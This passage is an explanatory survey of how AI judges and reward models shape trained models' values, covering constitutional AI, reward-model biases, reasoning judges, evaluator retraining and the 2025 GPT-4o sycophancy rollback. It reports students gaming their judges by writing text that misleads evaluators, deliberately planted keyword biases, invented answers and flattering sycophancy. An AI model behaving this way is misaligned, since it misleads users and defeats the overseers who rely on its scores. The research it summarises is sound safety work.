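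The cause of self-preference matters too. *UDA* lists several possible causes, including a preference for text to which the judge itself assigns high probability. This preference would also affect how the judge ranks the model's own answers, since some are more typical of the model than others. It would favour whatever the model already tends to write, much like the log-probability score that Fu and colleagues analysed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests whether changing the style of the answers or the post-training data reduces self-preference in open-ended tasks, which are closer to questions of value than the mathematics problems in some other large comparisons.

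The judge prompt can reveal who wrote an answer. *UDA* reviews findings that large models favour their own answers when the authors are anonymous, and do so less when the prompt gives the real names, while smaller models favour their own answers more when the names appear. The phrase "your above response" in the grading question also identifies the author, so even a prompt without criteria can contain information that affects the score.

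Character training, which gives a model a particular personality, also affects its verdicts. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score identical stories, and their scores differed. But the judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. In the earlier calculation, a self-judge's bonus for gambling grew as fast as its own gambling. Garg's results support the assumption that training a disposition into a model changes its verdicts, but they suggest that the verdicts may favour that disposition only weakly. However, the judges scored fiction, so the results may not carry over to judging bets.

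### How a principle becomes a reward

Constitutional AI is meant to replace the judge's unstated preferences with written principles. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 to train a harmless assistant without asking people to identify harmful outputs. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applied it to five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, insistence on having an identity, and risk-seeking.

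The researchers first generated questions designed to bring out each trait. A second model then wrote two answers to each question. They chose a model that was only partway through training to be helpful because its answers varied more, which increased the spread described earlier and made each pair more likely to contain a real difference.

Next, they gave the question and both answers to a feedback model, which acted as the judge. This was a pretrained model without fine-tuning. Its prompt contained several worked examples, the conversation, one principle, and the two answers as options A and B. It didn't have to write a verdict. The researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter and rescaled the two so that they added up to one. If A had a probability of 0.36 and B had 0.12, for example, the label would be

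t = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.

These labels train a reward model. With r_A and r_B as its scores for the two answers, the loss for one pair is

loss = −t · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − t) · log σ(r_B − r_A).

The reward model's loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals the judge's label t, where r_A and r_B are the scores for the two answers. For a label of 0.75, this means a gap of log 3, or about 1.10, so the gap reflects the judge's uncertainty. A hard label of 1 would push the scores apart without limit. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant using the reward model's scores as the reward.

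Kundu and colleagues wrote four principles for each trait and drew one at random for every comparison, because the 2022 work had found that a mixture gave a more robust reward model than a single principle. The reward model therefore learns roughly the average of the labels that the four principles would give. If they would label the first answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.65, so a badly worded fourth principle weakens the preference for that answer without reversing it.

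Besides the principle, the judge's prompt contained worked examples that showed which sort of answer to choose. With a pretrained model, such examples can matter as much as the instruction. The judge made all its comparisons before reinforcement learning began. Once the assistant started writing answers unlike those in the original pairs, the reward model had to extrapolate, without new comparisons from the judge.

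### One general principle or several specific ones

To find out how much of this detail was necessary, Kundu and colleagues also trained a second reward model with principles only about which answer was best for humanity. They compared it with the one trained on principles about the five traits, and both models had 175 billion parameters. Each test question had one risky and one harmless answer. For instance, a model might have to say whether it would endorse a statement about shaping the world's politics and economy to serve its goals.

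The reward model trained on specific principles gave the harmless answer the higher score more reliably than earlier reward models based on human feedback or the existing constitution did. The one trained on the general principle was only slightly weaker. It also recognised conventional harm, such as toxic or illegal advice, better than a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Smaller models had trouble detecting some traits. For example, only the larger models of the time could recognise a wish to keep one's options open as a possible problem.

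The researchers then trained an assistant with the general reward model and human feedback on helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it almost as helpful and harmless as an assistant trained with the earlier constitution, and it expressed less desire for power or survival. So a single vague sentence was enough to change several traits it didn't name.

Specific principles still gave finer control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares constitutional training with legal interpretation, argues that a model uses its training data to interpret a phrase like "good for humanity". Its interpretation may then favour perspectives that are common in that data, and developers may find this hard to detect before deployment. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback: a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. A judge asked what is best for humanity might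 approve of a risky investment in a poor country but disapprove of an equally risky bet at a casino, and developers could not predict this from the prompt.

These principles all pushed in the same direction, and none told the judge to reward the desire for power or to prefer risky answers. The comparison therefore shows how much detail a principle needs, but gives little evidence about whether reversing it would reverse the outcome. The test questions also measured what models say about themselves, and the researchers state that such statements needn't reflect any real desire. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still hadn't investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

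### The same rule in a longer list

Drawing one principle at a time, as Kundu and colleagues did, avoids a problem that affects judges with long instructions. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether an answer broke one rule, then whether it broke any rule in a list containing that rule. The judges often contradicted themselves by failing an answer on the single rule but passing it on the whole list.

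A parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the answer called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no major violation when it saw 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. In another case, the answer encouraged a tipsy person to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B counted this as encouraging illegal behaviour under the single rule, but described it as encouraging safe behaviour when it had all 57.

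The inconsistency was almost always toward leniency, and in every model that Liao and colleagues tested, it grew with the number of rules. Further training of the judge and clearer rules reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not.

In a self-training loop, this leniency would weaken the effect of every rule as the list grew. Suppose a judge with one rule rejects 60 per cent of answers that break it and 5 per cent of the others. Each round of selection then multiplies the odds of rule-breaking by 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. If a long list lowers the rejection rates to 20 and 2 per cent, the multiplier is 0.82. A model that starts out breaking the rule half the time would do so about 1 per cent of the time after five rounds with the short prompt and 27 per cent of the time with the long one, even though both prompts state the rule in the same words. Adding other sentences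 to the prompt can also let a competing reward, such as one for helpfulness, outweigh the rule.

### From a list of principles to a character

Anthropic's constitution has changed considerably since these experiments. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* contrasts the 2022 list of principles, which were sampled during training, with a later document on who Claude should be and why. In late 2025, before Anthropic had announced that document, a researcher extracted long passages of it from a Claude model. Anthropic then confirmed that it had used the text in supervised training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution in the same explanatory style. The company wrote in *Claude's new constitution* that the new version replaces standalone principles with reasons but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

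This change made the constitution training material as well as an instruction to a judge. A model that learns from such a text in supervised training may adopt its values before any judge scores an answer, and a judge built from that model would apply those values even with an empty prompt. Claude's behaviour is therefore a poor test of the constitution's effect as a judge prompt. Testing the text on models that Anthropic didn't train would be cleaner.

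### A constitution with adjustable weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B in *From Constitutions to Control*. They first used Claude Opus 4.7 to break the January constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving feedback that is too harsh. For the experiments, they kept the 89 criteria that varied enough among the answers or that they meant to adjust.

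Each of the three models wrote candidate answers, scored them on every criterion and ranked them under the guidance of the constitution. The researchers then looked for weights that would reproduce the rankings from the scores. An answer's reward is

r(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w₈₉s₈₉(y),

where s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. A positive weight means that answers with more of the behaviour tended to rank higher, when the other scores were equal. This turns the judge's preferences into a list of numbers that a developer can read and edit.

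The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS and close to zero for Qwen, but positive for Gemma. A clear written instruction therefore did not guarantee even the sign of the judge's preference. The three models had different weights of their own and ranked different sets of answers, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the results to vary. Liao and colleagues' results raise another possibility, that one instruction among so many had little influence.

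An instruction shifts the preference a judge already has, but may not reverse it. Suppose that, without instructions, a judge prefers the gambling answer to the cautious one by 0.8 in log-odds, and that a sentence in favour of caution reduces this by 0.5. The judge still prefers the gambling answer by 0.3. With exponential reweighting at β = 1, a model that initially gambles 30 per cent of the time would gamble 51 per cent of the time after three rounds with the sentence and 83 per cent without it.

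Gaebler and colleagues corrected Gemma's preference by changing the weight directly. They then had the trained models rate the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. As the penalty on sycophancy grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

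Scoring sycophancy required care because agreement may be sincere. The judge compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance had changed. Shapira and colleagues' penalty for sycophancy requires a way to detect it, and this comparison is one practical option.

The political experiment comes closest to directly testing the effect of reversing an evaluator's preferences. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the reverse. When they favored conservative argument, an answer that scored one point higher than its rival on conservative argument and one point lower on liberal argument gained β standard deviations of reward over it, where β is the strength of the adjustment. They then fine-tuned the model on the highest-reward answer to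 each prompt. The prompts, candidate pools and training procedure stayed the same, so only the evaluator differed.

All three models moved in the direction of the weights, including on political topics left out of training. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political lean among the existing models tested for comparison. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the gambling study's single swap to a min-risk oracle, because it varies the evaluator step by step and repeats the result in three models. But each model went through only one round of selection from a fixed pool, so the experiment doesn't test whether the shift would compound or reverse in a loop.

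Changing the weight on one value sometimes affected others. On requests where the more helpful answer was also the less safe one, raising the weight on helpfulness produced more harmful answers. It also made some models more liberal, most clearly when Gemma had a strong conservative weighting. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness.

The form of the evaluator can also limit which biases it passes on. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and GPT-OSS models trained with them recommended more stereotypical jobs and films. Rewards built from the criteria passed on very little of the bias. One criterion measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none measured which gender benefited, so the reward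 had few ways to represent a preference for the stereotype.

### Changing only the words

In the political experiment, the researchers kept the constitution the same and changed only the numerical weights after the judge had finished scoring, so the result doesn't show that wording alone sets the direction. To show that, an experiment would have to keep the judge, the candidate pool and the training method fixed, reverse one instruction, and find that the target value moved the other way.

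*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It shows that rubric changes can preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark but shift its preferences elsewhere, and that the shift carries over to models trained on the judge's labels. Wording can therefore change a trained model's behaviour without any change to the judge's parameters. The constitutional experiments add that one principle can lower several related traits at once, and Gemma's weight on sycophancy shows that an explicit instruction may fail to give the judge the intended preference. None of these results establishes that opposite instructions would move a value such as risk-taking in opposite directions, or that the effect would last over many rounds when a model judges itself.

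Before training, a developer can have the judge score the same candidate pool with and without the instruction. The difference in agreement is the instruction's effect on the judge. If the instruction lowers agreement with risk from +0.4 to +0.1, it is working, but the value will probably still rise.

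## What the judge is built from: base model and reasoning

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large part of the internet and training it further on a far smaller set of preference comparisons. If the language model already favored some values, the reward model's scores may favor them too. Two reward models built from different language models could then train on identical comparisons and still shift a student model's values in different directions.

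### Every word as a possible answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 models. The researchers had them score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

A researcher can rank every possible one-word answer from best to worst, without sampling, because a language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens (words and pieces of words) and each can be scored as an answer. In earlier work, Christian used this method on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

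The researchers measured this contrast using two word lists from psycholinguistics. The Big Two dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For the ten-model comparison, they scored only the words on these lists. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the median rank of each category because reward models have no common scale.

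On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is good evidence that the models were responding to meaning, because a model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would have ranked it high for both questions.

The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words (about relationships) and no agency words (about individual achievement), while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families therefore had more communion words than agency words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models.

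The results for the moral foundations were less consistent. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way on both questions, so part of it may be a tendency to rank those words higher whatever the question.

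### The same leaning in the language models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they were built from should have them too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same split in both the pretrained models and the versions later trained to follow instructions.

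They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward model. Rearranging the exponential reweighting formula to find the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) · log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ) + constant.

DPO's implicit reward has this form, but the algebra also works for two unrelated models, provided both give some probability to every answer. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

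The raw ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log ratio is 6.9, which is enormous, although neither model would ever write the token. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

score(y) = ½ (p_Gemma + p_Llama) · log( p_Llama / p_Gemma ).

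The meaningless token now scores about 0.000000003. A word with a probability of 0.05 under Gemma and 0.60 under Llama scores 0.81. The measure's ability to find real changes in values was tested on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten ranked at the top.

In a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models tested, which included Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size, so it isn't limited to small models.

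### How much preference data shrinks the gap

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own in pairs, one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings within each pair. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Four other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback collection.

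In the Skywork pair, the difference was widest at the first saved checkpoint and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision". The difference stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, so more passes over the same data would probably not have eliminated it.

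The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. The Llama and Gemma models came close together on agency and communion only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

That figure is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and still differed from both other families after training on the largest set. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. Training on 100,000 comparisons might also close the gap on two dimensions of value but not on others.

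### From the reward model to the student

Christian and colleagues expect language models trained on these reward models' scores to pick up the same preferences, but they did not train any to test this.

The compounding described earlier makes this reasonable. Suppose half of a model's answers to questions about careers stress independence and half stress family. One reward model scores the independence answers 0.1 higher than the family answers, and a second scores them 0.1 lower. After ten rounds at β = 1, 73 per cent of answers would stress independence under the first reward model and 27 per cent under the second. Both reward models might still get the same score on a benchmark of answer quality.

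The word rankings don't show whether such a gap exists between full answers to ordinary questions. When the judge compares full answers, its preference between "freedom" and "love" competes with its preferences about length, accuracy and tone. A student's values would also change little if its own answers hardly differed from one another in agency or communion.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained students against reward models with different base models, though they measured other traits. They built one reward model on Qwen3 1.7B and one on Llama 3.2 1B, training both on comparisons from the same pool. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen student and a Llama student against each reward model, running every combination with three random seeds.

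They tested the results with two sets of questions. One contained 300 ordinary factual questions. The other covered roughly 300 studies, laws, novels and companies that don't exist, where an honest model would say it couldn't verify the item.

| Student | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
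| Qwen | Qwen-based | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 98% | 30% |

From the same starting point, each student invented far less when trained against the Llama-based reward model and more when trained against the other. But the students trained against the Llama-based model typically explained how to look the answer up, even for easy questions, so they had not learned the limits of their own knowledge. The Llama student's share of correct answers to the factual questions fell from 35 to 2 per cent under this training.

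The two reward models were equally accurate, agreeing with the reference labels on 79.8 per cent of held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues matched their accuracy by training the Qwen-based model on only 3,000 comparisons, because it was much better than the other model when both had equal data. The reward models therefore differed in training data as well as in base model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that equally accurate reward models can differ in their influence. Both reward models were also trained on far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so whatever they inherited had little chance to fade.

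The reward models' scores before training would have predicted the rise in invention but not the collapse. On the starting models' answers, the Qwen-based reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty by 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations, and invention rose. The Llama-based one scored the two about equally on the Qwen student's answers, yet invention collapsed. It gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as lists of resources, and by the end of training it scored the student's deflections about half a standard deviation above the student's inventions. Rewarding one trait had also changed another, as in the hitchhiking experiments.

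Neither reward model gave consistently higher or lower scores to sycophantic answers, meaning those that adopted a user's wrong suggestion. As the covariance result would suggest, the students' tendency to give such answers barely changed under either model.

Sharing a base model with the student had a limited effect on the judge. Reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but students were no better at exploiting a reward model from their own family than one from another family.

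The student's base model also affects how its values change. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a model of polite speech from cognitive science to track how language models weigh competing aims during training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that performance depended much more on which model wrote the answers than on which model evaluated them. That experiment measured task success, and two evaluators can lead to the same test score while differing on something the test doesn't measure. Still, a student with strong initial habits may respond weakly to any judge.

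### Judges that reason before they score

Some judges write out an analysis before giving a score, and others give the score immediately. The reasoning judges usually do better on standard tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether reasoning judges also produce better students where no program can check the answer.

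The researchers, most of them at Meta, needed a fixed standard for comparison. They chose gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Its instructions stressed following the user's request precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then practised with reinforcement learning, earning

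1 − (predicted score − true score)² / 81

for each valid score. An error of three points earned 0.89 and an error of nine earned nothing.

Next, they trained three students (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, each against one small judge at a time. They kept the gold-standard judge out of training and used it to score the students' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. This let them check whether a student was improving or only learning to get higher scores from its own judge.

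Every student trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Scores from the training judge climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. With a larger training judge, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

Models trained with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got rising scores from the gold-standard judge throughout training. Several further experiments narrowed down the cause. The table gives the match with the gold-standard judge as Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how closely two raters' scores agree, with 100 for a perfect match.

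| Training judge | Match with gold standard | Students' result under gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High scores |

How closely a judge matched the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers barely predicted how training would turn out. The judge with the closest match, which used rubrics that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt, led to reward hacking. Two judges with nearly identical match scores, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. During training, the student keeps producing kinds of answers that did not exist when the fixed set was compiled.

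Judges that learned to reason without seeing the gold-standard judge's reasoning failed in the same way as judges that didn't reason. When Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter analyses, averaging 200 or 43 tokens instead of 982, the students did worse, and they did worst at 43 tokens. A reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion parameters slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

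They also tried judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each answer's reward was the share of the student's other attempts that it beat. This took roughly six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of attempts. Again, only the student trained with the reasoning judge scored well.

The Llama student trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to get high scores by writing text that misled judges instead of doing what users asked. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The text also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter student beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90 per cent of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. Changing the gold-standard judge's prompt to target the problem didn't fix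 it.

The reasoning judges may have copied the gold-standard judge more faithfully, including its blind spots. A student could then learn to exploit a weakness that the small judge shared with the larger gold-standard judge. The non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, so their students' tricks visibly failed under the gold standard.

Liu and colleagues didn't track a target value, so their work can't show, for example, whether reasoning makes a judge more cautious. But the judges' instructions called for helpfulness, and the student that earned excellent marks had become much less helpful. The change also came late. Gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so someone who read only the early answers would probably have found little wrong. A developer who relies on a second, stronger judge to check for value drift also needs to read some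 answers, particularly after scores suddenly improve.

### Retraining the evaluator

Students learn to produce answers that a reward model has never seen, so an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this remedy on a model they had deliberately biased by training it to overuse one keyword. The keyword appeared in 19 per cent of the model's answers at the start and in 100 per cent after one ordinary course of reinforcement learning.

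In each later iteration, they had the best student so far write four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and asked GPT-4.1 to rank the answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined set, and used it to train the original model again from the start. In a self-training loop, by contrast, each round continues training the student from the previous round.

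In the first three iterations, the bias grew at about the same rate despite the retraining. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth. By then, so many of the added comparisons had the keyword in both answers that the training data linked the keyword less strongly to winning. But the quality of the student's answers, as judged by GPT-4.1, also improved more slowly in the fifth iteration. Bias and quality were strongly correlated in this model's answers, and weakening the reward for bias also weakened the reward for quality.

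Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist reward hacking ran into the same trade-off. The win rates in the table are against the original model.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM averages the weights of several reward models, RRM adds training examples meant to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and InfoRM limits how much information the reward model can keep about an answer.

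Hahm and colleagues also tested four public reward models that had no prior exposure to this student's answers. When two answers had similar content, these models scored the one without the keyword higher. Yet when they were used to select the best of several answers from the student, the keyword became more common. So an evaluator that slightly penalizes a trait can still increase it if the trait tends to appear in better answers. A test on carefully matched pairs would not have detected this effect.

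The researchers built the bias into the model, so these changes may happen at a different speed when a bias arises by accident. The researchers also leave open whether the effect occurs in ordinary training. Still, a loop that retrains its evaluator could need several rounds before the retraining visibly affects a value, and the student would keep changing in the meantime.

Training a reward model on more comparisons at the outset helps reduce reward hacking in general. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, then calculated what share of the gain in score was not matched by a gain under two larger reward models. That share was 42 per cent for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17 per cent for those trained on 80,000.

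### Several evaluators

Using more than one evaluator, as Sarr did to rescue a failed run, is another way to dilute a single model's preferences. Under weak pressure, the push that an averaged score gives a value depends on the average of the judges' covariances with that value. If one judge's covariance with risk is +0.06 and another's is −0.04, their average is +0.01, and the value will rise slowly. If ten judges all have a covariance of +0.05, averaging their scores has the same effect as using one of them but takes more compute.

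Combining a Llama-based with a Gemma-based reward model could therefore offset their opposite leanings on agency and communion. On other traits, evaluators from different developers may all lean the same way. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people and language-model judges compared short stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55 per cent of the time, while the combined judges preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. Each of the five judge set-ups had the same strong preference on its own. The paper links this preference partly to surface style. Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, than the other stories were. Training a student on the average of these five judges would push it in nearly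 the same direction, and nearly as strongly, as training it on any one of them.

Wang and colleagues tried a stricter rule than averaging. They gave the student the lower of two scores, one from each reward-model family, so that an answer needed a high score from both. The trained student beat its starting version in 61 per cent of comparisons, against 67 per cent with a single reward model. A simpler method raised the figure to 71 per cent. The researchers scored a random fifth of the answers with the two larger reward models and penalised any that the small one had greatly overrated. This method requires trustworthy scores to check against, which are easier to get for quality than for a contested value.

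### Models that reward each other

In the setups described so far, evaluators and students had separate roles. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trained two models at once, and each supplied the other's reward. Each model answers the same problem 12 times. Model A earns 1 for each answer that matches model B's most common answer and 0 otherwise, and B is scored the same way against A's most common answer. Neither model sees the correct answer or helps choose the answer it is scored against.

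The researchers paired Qwen models with Llama models of similar size and trained them on mathematics problems, giving one model in each pair a reworded version of the problem. Training raised their average scores on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points. Models that learned from their own majority answer gained less and collapsed during long training. By the end, the paired 7- and 8-billion-parameter models scored about 22 points higher than these models on one mathematics test.

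Pairs of models from different families did better than pairs from the same family because their models made different mistakes. One model can correct the other on problems that exactly one of them gets right. Before training, these made up 29 to 31 per cent of problems for pairs from different families, compared with 19 to 25 per cent for pairs from the same family.

Yang and colleagues also prove when the correction succeeds, for a single problem with one right answer and all wrong answers lumped together. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two models answer correctly. If each model learns from its own majority, it ends up always right when its probability starts above 0.5 and always wrong when it starts below. If the models learn from each other at the same rate, both end up always right when

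p_A + p_B > 1

and both end up always wrong when the sum is less than 1. With starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, separate training would leave the second model always wrong, while joint training would make both of them right.

All of the experiments measured reasoning ability, and nobody has reported the same test for a value. But the proof doesn't require the favoured answer to be true, so it also applies to a choice between a coin flip and a sure 50 dollars. Suppose model A takes the flip 70 per cent of the time. If it trained on its own majority answer, it would come to take the flip every time. If it were paired with a model that takes the flip 40 per cent of the time, both models would come to take it every time. If the partner took the flip only 20 per cent of the time, both would end up always choosing the sure 50 dollars.

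## A deployed case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed a set of changes, including a new reward signal, that had weakened an older signal. The episode resembles the experiments in which researchers adjusted an evaluator's weights, except that OpenAI also changed several other things.

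### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints started right away. ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

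According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account on 2 May.

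### How new weights can reverse a preference

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their "relative weighting" shape how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

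OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the scores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. The ratings signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the primary signal, the total reward is

R = w · (primary score) + (1 − w) · (ratings score),

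and the flattering answer's lead over the frank one is

w(0.4 − 0.8) + (1 − w)(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.6 − w.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Lead for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

The model, its two answers and the scores from each signal are the same in every row, but the flattering answer gets the higher combined score when the primary signal's weight drops below 0.6. If the model starts out flattering in 30 per cent of its answers, one round of exponential reweighting at β = 5 lowers that share to 14 per cent with the top row's weights and raises it to 41 per cent with the bottom row's.

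A developer can cause this reversal without changing the primary signal's weight. If that weight stays at 1 and the ratings signal is added with weight v, the flattering answer leads by 0.6v − 0.4, which is positive once v exceeds two thirds. The spread of the scores also matters. If the ratings scores were twice as far apart, the primary signal would need a weight above 0.75, instead of 0.6, to keep the frank answer ahead.

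OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have pushed the model toward flattery. Small effects could add up to that result. If the frank answer scores 0.20 higher than the flattering one and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08, any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.12, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the reversal.

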